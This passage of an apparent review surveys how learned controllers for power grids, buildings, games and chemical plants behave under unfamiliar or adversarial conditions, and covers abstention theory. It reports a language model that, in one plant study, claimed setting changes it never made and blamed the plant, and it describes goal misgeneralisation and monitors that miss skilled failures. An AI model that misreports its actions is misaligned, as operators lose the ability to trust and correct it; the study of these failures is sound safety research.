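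Most alarms were not followed by a blackout. The winner ran the grid for about 132 simulated days, so at 0.63 alarms a day it would have sent about 83. The same calculation gives about 106 for the runner-up. Some of those alarms were probably reasonable, since the agent may have then fixed a real problem. But a false alarm carried no penalty beyond using up one unit of the alarm budget, so the contest measured whether agents could time a limited number of warnings. Measuring calibration would have required each agent to state a probability of failure.

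### The runner-up's collapse

The runner-up's failure in one January week is the contest's clearest example of an agent that kept acting as its situation got worse. During an attack on the evening of 6 January, it sent its last alarm more than an hour before the blackout and ran out of alarm budget. It then made a long series of switching actions that took the grid far from its normal layout. Marot and colleagues write that it did not seem to know what it was doing or where it was going, which they consider typical of a greedy agent, one that picks the best-looking action at each step without planning ahead. The winner got through the same period with four actions and failed only 19 steps before the end of the week, with enough budget left to warn the operator 20 minutes ahead.

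This record shows that the runner-up kept acting. Another agent survived the same evening with fewer actions, which suggests that the switching did harm. However, the opponent may have attacked different lines for each agent, though it attacked both at the same times. Marot and colleagues do not report what would have happened if the runner-up had stopped switching, or give any measure of its confidence during the sequence.

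Neither finalist was a purely learned policy. The winner used a neural network to predict how actions would affect the spare capacity on each line, searched for sequences of up to four actions, and simulated the best candidates. It sent an alarm only if it found no sequence that would relieve an existing overload. The runner-up used rules and simulation to choose from a database of effective actions. Its alarms depended partly on rules about overloads and disconnected lines, and partly on a learned model that estimated how appropriate an alarm was. The model allowed an alarm if its estimate was above 70 percent, and it raised the alarm score by a few points on validation runs. Both agents also used actions learned by the winner of an earlier contest.

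The alarms therefore came mostly from checks on the state of the grid, not from a policy's confidence in its own choice. Still, nine of the sixteen blackouts came with a usable warning, which is evidence against a strong form of the claim that controllers give no sign of trouble. The results don't show what an ordinary neural network's probabilities would have been in the same hour.

### Why a better agent's failures are harder to foresee

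To test how well simple rules could predict blackouts, Marot and colleagues attached the same alarm rules to two agents. One always did nothing, and the other was an expert agent that simulated many possible corrections and sent the best. Each ran 24 month-long scenarios and completed none, so every scenario ended in a blackout that a rule could have predicted.

The basic rule sent an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. An improved rule also simulated losing each line the opponent might attack, and sent an alarm if the resulting load exceeded a set limit, unless it had sent one recently.

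| Alarm rule | Do-nothing agent | Expert agent |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| With simulated line losses | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

When a line is already out, an overload is a reliable sign that an agent that never responds will fail. It is much weaker evidence that the expert agent will fail, because the expert can often fix the overload. Suppose ten dangerous overloads occur in a month and the expert resolves nine. A rule that sends an alarm at each overload is then wrong nine times out of ten, and if the overloads occur close together, it may have no alarm budget left for the one that leads to a blackout.

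The expert's remaining failures are also harder to predict, because it has already prevented the blackouts with simple causes. In those that remain, several problems interact or the grid collapses soon after a line is lost. Marot and colleagues found that most of the failed alarms they examined occurred either because the agent had used up its budget or because the grid collapsed too soon after an attack for any alarm to fall in the window. Simulating line losses in advance added seven successful alarms for the do-nothing agent but only three for the expert.

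An engineer who tests a monitor on a weak controller may overestimate how well the monitor will work on a better controller. Improving the controller can reduce the number of failures but raise the share that come without warning. Marot and colleagues suggest learning the alarm from data, but leave this for future work.

### Line outages outside the training data

The later L2RPN contests, in 2022 and 2023, took up future energy sources and carbon neutrality. Some work outside the contests has directly tested what happens when the grid differs from those in the training data. In *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025) trained neural networks to copy the switching actions of two simulation-based expert agents on a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. They trained the networks on data from the full grid and six versions with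 one line missing, then tested them with either of two other lines missing.

They compared a fully connected network, which receives all the measurements as a single list, with two graph networks, which pass information between pieces of equipment along the connections of the grid. The homogeneous graph network links only equipment that is currently connected, while the heterogeneous one also links equipment on different busbars of the same substation. To set an upper limit, they also trained heterogeneous networks on the two test outages.

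| Agent | Agreement with expert, familiar grids | Agreement with expert, new outages | Days completed, new outages | Days completed with simulation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | – | – | 54.2% | – |
| Fully connected | 76.6% | 34.7% | 83.7% | 87.9% |
| Homogeneous graph | 73.0% | 61.1% | 86.1% | 89.3% |
| Heterogeneous graph | 78.5% | 65.1% | 88.0% | 91.5% |
| Heterogeneous graph, trained on these outages | – | 80.7% | 92.7% | 95.0% |

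The fully connected network's agreement with the expert fell by more than half, but the network still completed far more days than an agent that did nothing. De Jong and colleagues offer two explanations. Several actions may work in the same situation, so disagreeing with the expert is not always a mistake. A few difficult days may also produce a large share of the unusual situations, which would lower the agreement rate much more than the number of completed days. The expert that supplied the correct answers for the new outages completed only 86.3 percent of the days itself.

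The policies kept acting on unfamiliar grids, and on average their actions were much better than doing nothing, which contradicts the claim of harm. But the last column of the table is evidence that some individual commands were harmful. De Jong and colleagues noticed that the networks occasionally failed through a single bad action, so they added a check that simulated each proposed action and replaced it with the do-nothing action if it would push a line over its limit. With this check, the fully connected network completed about four more days in every hundred under the new outages, so on those days doing nothing at the right moment was better than following the policy.

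The policy also issued harmful commands on familiar grids. Under outages that the training data had covered, the check raised the fully connected network's result from 86.3 to 89.6 percent, a gain of 3.3 percentage points. The gain under new outages was slightly larger, at 4.2 points. Most of the check's benefit therefore came from correcting mistakes that the policy would have made even on familiar grids.

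### Attacks on contest winners

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested agents from earlier L2RPN contests under much harsher conditions in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*. An adversary could disconnect a line every 50 steps, or about every four hours. It could choose from about a sixth of the lines, none of which would cause an immediate blackout if disconnected. Each run lasted at most 864 steps, or three days.

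On a grid of 36 substations, the winner of one 2020 contest survived an average of 738 steps without attacks and 55 when an adversary attacked lines at random. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning to maximize damage reduced this to 35 steps. Random outages alone therefore caused most of the decline. On a smaller grid of 14 substations, survival for an agent of the same design fell less sharply, from 813 steps to 343 under random attacks and 160 under the trained adversary.

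Performance in normal conditions was a poor guide to performance under attack. In a separate comparison, the contest winner lasted 790 steps without attacks and the third-placed agent lasted 451. Against an adversary that had trained on the third-placed agent, the winner lasted 118 steps and the third-placed agent lasted 186.

Pan and colleagues then retrained the winner's design while the trained adversary cut lines. Survival rose from 65 steps to 308 under random attacks, and from 46 to 333 under the trained adversary. The retrained agent also completed every run that had no attacks. They report these results as the lowest of three evaluations, averaged over three trained models. Despite the improvement, the agent still lost the grid less than halfway through a typical attacked run.

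In one example attack, the adversary cut the same line for the original and the retrained agent. One step later, the original agent had an overloaded line elsewhere, while the retrained agent had spread the load better. By the sixth step the original agent's grid was becoming unstable, and it soon blacked out, but the retrained agent kept its grid running.

This comparison shows that a better policy could have saved the grid, but not that the original agent's actions made things worse. Pan and colleagues report a do-nothing agent's score only for runs without attacks. The grid might have collapsed just as quickly, or sooner, if the original agent had done nothing. The experiment therefore supports the claim that agents keep acting in conditions they can't handle, but only partly tests the claim that their actions cause harm. The paper does not report the agents' confidence.

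### False measurements

In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) tested policies that regulate voltage by adjusting generators and energy storage. They altered the measurements the policies received by up to 5 percent and let the grid respond to the resulting commands according to its true state. Because they changed only the measurements, any extra damage had to come through the commands.

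Their attack did not require the policy's internal weights. They changed each measurement slightly up and down, recorded how the policy's output responded, and repeatedly moved the measurements in the direction that distorted the output most. They compared this with random errors of the same overall size. They tested policies trained with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and A2C, as well as a model predictive controller, which plans its actions using an approximate model of the grid. The rewards below are negative because they measure energy losses, overloads and voltage violations, so values closer to zero are better.

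| Grid | Controller | Accurate measurements | Random errors | Errors chosen to distort commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 buses | Model predictive | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| 6 buses | PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| 6 buses | A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| 39 buses | Model predictive | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| 39 buses | PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| 39 buses | A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

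With accurate measurements, the learned policies did about as well as the model-based controller, and better on the small grid. They did much worse under the chosen errors. The results varied widely between test samples, and PPO's average on the larger grid improved under random errors, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap under chosen errors is large enough to support the claim of harm, because a competent controller with similarly distorted measurements avoided most of the loss.

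In one attack, the researchers used false measurements to try to overload a particular line. The PPO policy responded by charging a storage unit at peak demand, which pushed more power through the line and overloaded it for more than eight hours of a 24-hour test. This is the same wrong-way battery command as in the earlier example of an overloaded line, and a watchdog timer would have missed it. But the researchers had searched for the errors that would do the most harm. The random errors better indicate how a faulty sensor might affect the policy, and their effects were smaller and less consistent.

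Chen and colleagues also attacked an agent on the L2RPN switching task. The attack cut its average survival from 17.9 steps to 4.9, while random errors cut it to 14.4. We can learn little about the fragility of a good agent from one that loses the grid within 90 minutes even with accurate measurements. The more useful finding is that the agent's value estimates for its best few actions were very similar, so a small change in the measurements could make a different action rank highest.

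This is the closest any of these grid experiments comes to recording a policy's confidence. If the gap between the top two values measures confidence, this agent was never very confident, yet it sent one definite action at every step. But a small gap can also mean that two actions are equally good. If the gap was already small with accurate measurements, a monitor tracking it would have had difficulty telling normal operation from an attack.

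### Replacing part of a team

Conditions can also change because other controllers behave differently. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024), Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues trained five PPO agents to cooperate in PowerGridworld, a simulator for energy systems with several controllers. Halfway through the test, they replaced some of the agents with others from a separately trained team with a similar score. Because the simulation was repeatable, they could compare each run with the same run without the replacement.

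Replacing one or two of the five agents with trained agents from outside the team had little effect, but performance fell sharply when three were replaced. All of these agents had performed well in their own teams, so the drop came from the mismatch between them. Replacing a single agent with an untrained one reduced performance even more. Fujimoto and colleagues did not include a run in which the agents stopped acting, so the results show the effect of changing the team but not whether the agents did more harm than doing nothing would have. They report performance over time but not the agents' confidence.

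### A policy that held up in unfamiliar conditions

The best counterexample comes from local distribution networks, which carry power from the transmission grid to customers. In *Batch-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Distribution Network Reconfiguration*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to open and close switches once an hour. The policy learned from a year of simulated operating records, without experimenting on the network. As the previous section explained, this kind of learning tends to overrate actions missing from the records. They reduced this risk by penalising the policy during training for departing from the behaviour policy, the mix of decisions that had produced the records.

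In the main test, that mix was 70 percent decisions from a model-based controller with slightly wrong line data, 24 percent decisions to leave the switches alone and 6 percent random changes. The researchers then tried two kinds of unfamiliar conditions on a 16-bus network. In one experiment, they switched the network every hour to a configuration that was not in the records. In the other, they disconnected the solar generation and added large loads, so that in a typical hour the power flowing in and out at the buses differed from the training average by about 1.3 times the largest deviation in the records.

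In both experiments, the learned policy's operating cost was lower than the behaviour policy's or nearly the same. The cost included energy losses, switching and a penalty for voltages outside the permitted range. The learned policy kept acting in conditions it had never seen, with acceptable results, which is evidence that learned policies do not always do harm when conditions change.

This result may not extend far. Gao and colleagues tested unfamiliar conditions only on a small network with 190 possible configurations, while the largest network in the study had more than 3.8 quadrillion. The design also ruled out the worst mistakes. Each action closed one switch and opened another, and the last layer of the neural network gave zero probability to any pair that would create a loop or disconnect part of the system. An agent in Grid2Op has far more opportunity to cause a blackout. The behaviour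 policy was also a modest standard for comparison, since some of its decisions were random.

The study's tests under ordinary conditions suggest that the penalty made a large difference. On a 33-bus network, when all the training records came from the model-based controller, that controller's cost for the test week was $1,686. The constrained policy cost $1,690, while policies trained on the same records by two standard reinforcement learning methods cost $6,186 and $7,359. These two policies kept acting and did far worse than the controller, even though nobody had changed the network or the loads to make the test difficult. Records from a single consistent controller contain few alternative actions, so an unconstrained method has little information with which to correct its overestimates.

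When only a tenth of the decisions in the records came from the model-based controller, the recorded operation cost $3,535 and the constrained policy reduced this to $2,389. The standard methods still cost more than the recorded operation, at $3,613 and $4,976, but by a much smaller margin. Staying close to recorded behaviour therefore seems most valuable when the records come from a good controller and contain little variety. It offers less protection if the recorded decisions are harmful in the new conditions.

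### The missing record of confidence

These studies show that agents keep acting in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, and some show that particular commands did harm. None reports the policy's own confidence when it failed, so they don't show whether it issued those commands with high confidence.

Many of the controllers computed numbers that could have helped answer this. The runner-up in the trust contest estimated how appropriate an alarm was. The batch-constrained policy assigned a probability to every permitted pair of switches, and the networks trained by de Jong and colleagues returned a number between 0 and 1 for each piece of equipment they could move. Researchers could save these numbers for the hour before each blackout and compare them with those from ordinary hours. They would also need to count how often similar values occurred without a blackout, because the trust contest showed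 that an alarm can easily respond to problems the agent goes on to solve.

The networks in the outage study would be a good place to start. Most of their training targets were zero, which meant leaving the equipment where it was, and the agent did nothing unless an output exceeded 0.5. If unfamiliar grids pushed the outputs towards their training average, as Kang and colleagues found with images, the agent would switch less often and its failures would look like inaction. If the outputs grew more extreme instead, it would go on switching with apparent confidence. Both patterns could produce the same fall in agreement with the expert, so an engineer would need the saved outputs to know which kind of monitor to build.

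## Experiments on other machines and in test environments

Some experiments outside power grids did record a sign of the controller's confidence before it failed. One used two simple games in which standing still was always safe, so every disaster came from the agent's own moves.

### Perfect in training, dangerous in new levels

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), Kenton, Filos and colleagues trained agents to cross a five-by-five grid to a goal square while avoiding one square of lava. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping on the lava, and 0 for running out of time after 50 steps. An agent that reaches the goal with probability *p* and otherwise ends in the lava averages 2*p* − 1, so standing still is better whenever *p* is below one half. These agents therefore had a reason to be cautious, which many training set-ups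 don't provide.

The agents learned by Q-learning with a neural network and then faced layouts they had not seen. Agents that performed perfectly on their training layouts still failed dangerously on new ones, and those trained with the standard method did so even after training on 1,000 layouts. When an agent missed the goal, it often walked into the lava instead of wandering until time ran out. An agent that stood still would have survived, so these failures show that the agents kept acting and that their actions did harm.

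Two changes reduced the catastrophes considerably. One was an ensemble that averaged the value estimates of nine separately trained networks. The other was a blocker, a classifier trained on a record of which moves had ended in lava. If the blocker classified the chosen move as too dangerous, the agent tried its next-best move, and the episode ended if no move passed. But with more than 100 training layouts, agents with the blocker solved fewer new layouts than agents without it, possibly because the blocker raised too many false alarms.

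Kenton and colleagues then moved to CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts on the left and must jump over lava to reach a coin on the right. They trained five agents with PPO on each of four sets of levels, ranging from 10 levels to 200. The ensembles did no better than a single agent, apart from a slight improvement with 10 training levels. They suspect the reason is the longer delay between the fatal move and the lava. In the grid, the fatal move comes one step before the lava, but in CoinRun the character jumps, cannot change course in the air, and lands in the lava several steps later. They did not try the blocker in this game.

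The rewards may also have contributed. In CoinRun, agents received 5 for reaching the coin and −5 for falling into lava or running out of time. A jump that succeeds with probability *p* then averages 10*p* − 5. For any *p* above zero, this is better than the −5 for standing still, so the rewards favored even very risky jumps.

The ensemble was more useful as a warning. Kenton and colleagues combined the average of the five agents' value estimates with their spread, and tested whether this number could predict a fall on 1,000 new levels. Including the spread clearly improved predictions one step ahead for agents trained on 10 levels. It helped less when they predicted ten steps ahead or trained on more levels. The agents' disagreement therefore carried some information about the coming failure, which is evidence against the claim that confidence always stays high. But the warning worked best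 one step before the fall, when the character is probably already in the air and a human could do nothing.

The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so these failures were due to too few examples rather than a change in conditions. A controller may do worse when conditions do change.

### Skilled pursuit of the wrong target

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe a CoinRun agent that failed while still playing skilfully. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it, avoided the obstacles and ran on to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skill in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. The reward was correct, since only the coin earned anything. But going right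 led to the coin in every training level, so training could not distinguish the two goals.

The same thing happened in other games. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests and trained in levels where keys were scarce. In levels with plenty of keys, it went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest, although half were useless.

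A success rate can conceal this failure. In a later replication, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the altered levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. *CoinRun* (2023) suggests that the small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

Unlike an agent that pursues the wrong goal, one that has memorised a sequence of moves may get stuck or move at random when its starting point changes. Langosco and colleagues used a statistical test to distinguish these two kinds of failure. The test compares how likely a path is if the agent is pursuing some goal with how likely it is under an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was pursuing a goal, whether the agent walked to the right place or the wrong one. For the erratic path, the probability was 0.07.

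A monitor that checks for clumsy behaviour, such as stalls, reversals or jerky commands, would therefore catch the erratic agent and miss the skilled one. Suppose a cooling controller was trained in an office where the lights came on only when people arrived. It might learn to cool whenever the lights were on. If the cleaners left them on overnight, it would cool an empty building smoothly and efficiently, and its commands would look normal. The monitor would need information about the purpose of the cooling to detect the error.

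PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward, but its estimates were no better a guide to whether the agent was succeeding. In CoinRun the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, with no discernible difference between levels that had a coin there and levels that didn't. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent continued through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. A monitor tracking the critic's estimate might have detected a drop at the wall, but not when the agent ran past the coin.

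More varied training helps if it varies the feature that matters. Placing the coin at random in only 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. By contrast, the agent in the 2023 replication had trained on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin on the right. An engineer has to know that the coin's position matters before varying it.

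### A real office with new sources of heat

In *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Wang and Dong (2025) trained a control policy in a neural-network model of a student office at Syracuse, then let it run the office's actual heating and cooling for three months. Conditions changed twice in ways the training data did not cover.

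The first change was that the students had moved out and the researchers had installed heat lamps to replace their body heat. The policy and the building model had both trained on data from before this change, and the model now overestimated the room's temperature. On 11 February the system kept cooling a room that had not reached its upper temperature limit, which wasted energy.

Jiang and colleagues then retrained both on about a month of data from January and February. On 11 March the weather was much warmer than on any day in that data. In the afternoon the room's temperature rose above its limit, and the policy sent a valid command to turn the cooling off. The controller was still running, though someone reading only the cooling output might have thought it had stopped.

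Retraining the policy on all the historical data, with the same building model, fixed the problem, so the fault lay in the policy's narrow training data, not the building model. Built-in constraints kept the model's response to heating and cooling in the right direction. These constraints made the simulated training more realistic, but they didn't limit what the policy would do on a day warmer than any it had trained on.

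The harm was small. Over the whole trial, the controller reduced the average daily temperature violation from 1.04 to 0.07 degree-hours compared with the baseline, and cut the load on the cooling coil by about 31 percent. But averages can hide short periods of poor control. Jiang and colleagues illustrate each failure with a single day, so we can't tell how often each occurred. They report temperatures and energy use for those days, but not the policy's confidence.

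### Why other building controllers degraded gently

Several learned controllers have worked well when moved from a simulator to a real building. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes one that Silvestri and colleagues trained on a simplified model of a building that stores heat in its structure. In simulation, it controlled temperature as well as an ideal model-based controller but used 29 percent more energy. Over a two-month cooling season in the real building, it controlled temperature 68 percent better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. Because the two comparisons use different baselines, they don't show that the controller improved in the real building, but its performance clearly did not collapse there.

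Such field tests are uncommon. The same review cites a survey by Wang and Hong in which only 11 percent of studies of reinforcement learning for building control tested a controller in a real building. Researchers are probably also more willing to install controllers that they expect to behave well.

In one home trial, the controller saved a significant amount of energy even though part of what it had learned was wrong. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested a policy that planned with a simple physical model of the house, made of two thermal resistances and one store of heat. Some of the learned values became unrealistic, including the coefficient for heat from the sun, which turned negative, as if sunshine cooled the house. This caused prediction errors, but the model's fixed structure prevented erratic control. The structure could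 limit mistakes directly because this controller, unlike the Syracuse office controller, used its physical model to choose actions during operation.

Engineers can also limit the commands a learned controller can give. In *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy can only adjust the thermostat setting in increments, within a comfortable range, and an ordinary feedback loop still operates the heating. At worst, the policy holds the house at one end of that range. Its designers also trained it on simulated buildings with randomly varied properties, so a new building is more likely to be familiar.

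Buildings tolerate control errors well. A room warms slowly, and most of the effect of a wrong command fades after the controller corrects it. A drone lacks this natural stability, and a car at speed leaves little time to correct a steering error. Good results in buildings are therefore weak evidence that a similar controller would degrade gently in a drone or a car.

### Language models supervising chemical plants

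Engineers have begun to test large language models as supervisors of industrial plants, where the model gives instructions to the conventional feedback loops that move the valves. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, gave several models this job on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. When an alarm sounded, the model received a summary of the plant's condition and returned a diagnosis and one action. It could change a set-point, activate a prepared protective routine or procedure, do nothing, or begin an orderly shutdown. A separate program rejected actions that broke fixed limits. It also simulated set-point changes and reconfigurations, and rejected any that would trigger the plant's automatic emergency shutdown.

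The test had 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise. With only the basic feedback loops, the plant tripped in 15 of the 39 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 prevented every trip when set to reason at length, and so did DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The plant tripped once with Sonnet 5 set to reason less and twice with GLM-5.2.

Sonnet 5 failed once, when a change in the composition of the raw material upset the plant and the model wrongly diagnosed a sticking valve. It activated the wrong protective routine and repeatedly corrected set points while liquid built up in one vessel, until the plant tripped. Every action was valid and had passed the checking program. With more reasoning, the same model identified the right cause under identical conditions and kept the plant running.

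A better choice of actions could therefore have saved the plant. But the basic loops also trip in this scenario without a supervisor, so the run does not show that the model's actions were worse than doing nothing. The model gave a definite wrong diagnosis, but we can't tell from that alone how confident it was.

Alhazmi also tested a fixed table of rules with the same set of actions and checks as the model. In the 15 difficult runs, the table kept the plant within its limits as well as the model did, although it identified the right cause in only two runs, compared with all 15 for the model. The restricted set of actions probably explains much of why the plant stayed within its limits.

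*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) varied the checks on a language model's actions in 20 fault scenarios on a simulated reactor and distillation column. Without a language model, 18 scenarios ended with the plant stopping. With Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, and no check on whether its actions were suitable, 13 did, so even this weak controller did better on average than no intervention. The number of stops fell to seven when a program checked the model's actions against fixed rules, but rose to 15 when a language model judged them instead. The three other models tested had between five and eight stops with checks in place.

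In four scenarios, the condenser, which turns vapour back into liquid, lost its cooling. Vyas and Mercangöz found that no single action they evaluated would have kept the plant running. The best response then may be to stop early or call for help, but a count of plant stops can't be used to tell whether a model recognised this.

### Whether language models declined when they should have

Alhazmi's models could shut the plant down safely and in an orderly way, but they never did, even in the three runs that tripped. However, the benchmark gave them little reason to. It scored an orderly shutdown as a failure, just like a trip, and shutting down was never the right answer because a conventional reference controller could keep the plant running in every scenario.

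Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, asked language models to judge commands without the information needed to do so. For example, "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable if a protective light beam is clear but dangerous if someone is blocking it. They wrote 15 pairs of cases, each with one command and two machine states that required opposite answers. A model got credit only if it was right in both states.

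| Model | Pairs right, command only | With rules | With rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |

Without the machine state, the two questions in a pair are identical, so the few correct pairs in the first two columns came from random variation. Given only the command, Mistral 7B allowed everything and Mistral Small denied everything, although neither had enough information to decide.

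The models could reply only "allow" or "deny", like a softmax policy with no option to abstain, so this does not measure whether they would have declined. Given the rules but no machine state, Llama and Qwen often failed to give a usable answer, and some replies mentioned the missing values. When Taukoor and colleagues allowed longer replies, both models gave a majority verdict in every case, although they had no more information.

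A second test allowed the model to refuse. Mistral 7B translated typed requests into machine commands, and 132 of the requests contained out-of-range values, attempts to bypass a protection or unverified claims of approval. It proposed commands for 123 of these, and for 83 when instructed to refuse unsafe requests. The instruction worked best where the model had the information to judge the request, as with out-of-range values, where proposals fell from 30 of 35 to seven. Mistral 7B is a small model, so these results are poor evidence of how the larger models in Alhazmi's trial would respond.

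Asking for more information is another way to decline. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), GPT-4o advised the operators of a reactor test rig and asked for more information when a situation was ambiguous. The model did not control the equipment, so asking did not leave the equipment waiting for a command.

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language models change settings on a real plant that supplies very dry air. The models brought the temperature or humidity into the target band in 12 of 14 runs. A safety layer refused 25 of their 61 commands, 15 because the model had chosen a setting that was off limits in that run and 10 because the change was too large. These refusals are weak evidence of dangerous intent or poor judgement, because the researchers had not told the models which setting they could change or by how much, so the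 models had to learn this from the refusals. One run ended after five refusals in a row because the model kept requesting changes after it had reached the limit.

In at least four runs, the models reported changes they had not made, which was the more worrying failure. In one, the model sent no command for three hours and ten minutes while it reported five changes to the setting, four of them with values it claimed to have read back. When it detected that the setting had not changed, it attributed this to the plant. Unlike the usual failure, in which a controller confidently takes the wrong action, this controller stopped acting but kept reporting confidently. A monitor that counted commands would have caught the failure, even though an operator relying on the model's reports would have missed it.

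A good test would record both whether a model identifies a hazard and what it then does. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for language models that control robots, records whether the model identified the hazard before acting, whether it carried out the hazardous action, and whether it first declined and then gave way when the user pushed back. This separates models that miss a hazard from models that identify it and act anyway. In building control, *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) found four papers in which a language model acted alone in low-risk tasks and none in which it did so in high-risk tasks, so that field has no record yet of whether models decline high-risk actions.

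### What simulation can and cannot show

In a simulation, the researcher chooses what will go wrong. *ADAPT* (2026) moves building controllers between summer and winter and between Stockholm and Arizona. *Building2Building* (2026) generates 6,000 simulated buildings and tests changes in goal, climate and construction, available controls, and building type. These changes are sensible, but neither set includes a false temperature reading. In the Syracuse office, by contrast, nobody planned the warm March day that led the policy to shut off the cooling.

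Researchers also choose how severe the conditions are. Alhazmi adjusted the difficult scenarios in advance so that the basic loops always tripped and the reference controller always recovered. This makes the comparison clean, but it leaves out cases where recovery is impossible, which would best test whether a controller would give up. In *OperAItor*, the simulator that checked proposed actions used the same equations as the simulated plant. An engineer's model of a real plant would be less accurate, so the check would probably work less well.

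Protection systems change how much harm a mistake causes. The games had none, so one bad jump was fatal. The simulated chemical plants had automatic shutdowns, so the same kind of mistake led to lost production instead of a fire. A simulation without such protection can overstate the damage a real plant would suffer. If the simulated protection always works, it can hide how far the controller would have pushed the plant. Researchers could find out how far by rerunning each failure from the same starting point, once with the protection switched off and once with the controller doing nothing, which would be far too dangerous on a real plant.

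## What mathematics says about abstaining

Whether a controller should abstain depends on how bad a wrong command would be, how bad the fallback would be, and how likely the controller is to be right. The basic rule for weighing these three factors dates from the 1950s. It requires the true probability that the controller is right, but distribution shift can make the controller's own estimate badly wrong. Later theorems therefore rely on other information, such as unlabelled measurements from the new conditions or a person who can answer questions.

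### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong command costs *W*, a right one costs nothing, and handing over to the fallback controller costs *F*. If the policy is right with probability *p*, acting costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average. This is less than *F* when

*p* > 1 − *F*/*W*.

Chow introduced this rule in 1957, in work on machines that read characters, and returned to it in 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the version for any number of options, in which a classifier abstains if its highest probability is at most 1 − *c*. Here *c* is the penalty for abstaining, on a scale where the penalty for an error is 1, so it equals *F*/*W*.

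If *W* is 100 and *F* is 5, the threshold is 0.95. A command with a 0.99 chance of being right has an expected loss of 1, so the controller should send it. At 0.90 the expected loss is 10, so the controller should use the fallback, which loses only 5. For the overloaded line described earlier, *F* is an excess of 10 MW and *W* is 60 MW, so the threshold is five-sixths, the same break-even point as before. If *F* equals *W*, as in Alhazmi's chemical plant benchmark, the threshold is zero and abstaining never reduces the expected loss.

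Small errors in confidence often do no harm. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that when the penalty for abstaining is *c* = 0.2, the decision to answer or abstain depends only on whether the probability is above 0.8, not on whether it is above 0.88 or 0.96.

Distribution shift can cause much larger errors. Suppose the policy's confidence is 0.99 but its true chance of being right has fallen to 0.70. The controller still acts, and the expected loss is 30, compared with 5 for the fallback. Raising the threshold to 0.98 would not change this decision. Raising it above 0.99 would, but the fallback would then also replace many good commands under normal conditions.

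*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, and that these are impossible to obtain in practice. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) expresses the best rule for abstaining in terms of the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. An operator can estimate that gap for ordinary conditions by comparing logged confidence with results, but has no log for the first severe storm. The operator also needs to estimate *F* for that storm, because the fallback may work less well in it too.

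### Trading coverage for fewer mistakes

A selective predictor combines an ordinary predictor with a rule for choosing which cases to accept, and it abstains on the rest. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) analysed the trade-off between coverage (the share of cases accepted) and risk (the error rate among them). An engineer can draw a risk-coverage curve by lowering the confidence threshold in steps and plotting the risk at each level of coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied selective prediction to deep networks, using held-out labelled data to find a threshold that keeps the risk below a chosen limit with high probability.

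The table shows an invented policy facing 1,000 decisions, with the same costs of 100 for a wrong command and 5 for the fallback.

| Cases the policy handles | Coverage | Wrong commands | Risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | – | 5,000 |
| 600 most confident | 60% | 6 | 1% | 2,600 |
| 800 most confident | 80% | 20 | 2.5% | 3,000 |
| All | 100% | 100 | 10% | 10,000 |

At 80 percent coverage the risk is 2.5 percent, below the 5 percent that Chow's rule allows for a single decision, but the total loss is higher than at 60 percent coverage. The additional 200 cases include 14 wrong commands, an error rate of 7 percent, so sending them to the fallback would have resulted in a lower loss. An operator who looks only at the average risk will let the policy act too often.

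The curve applies only to conditions like those the engineer measured it under. If a change in conditions made 30 percent of the 600 most confident commands wrong, the total cost at that threshold would rise to 20,000, four times the cost of never using the policy. An operator can check for this only afterward, by working out the right command for a sample of recent cases.

### Conformal prediction

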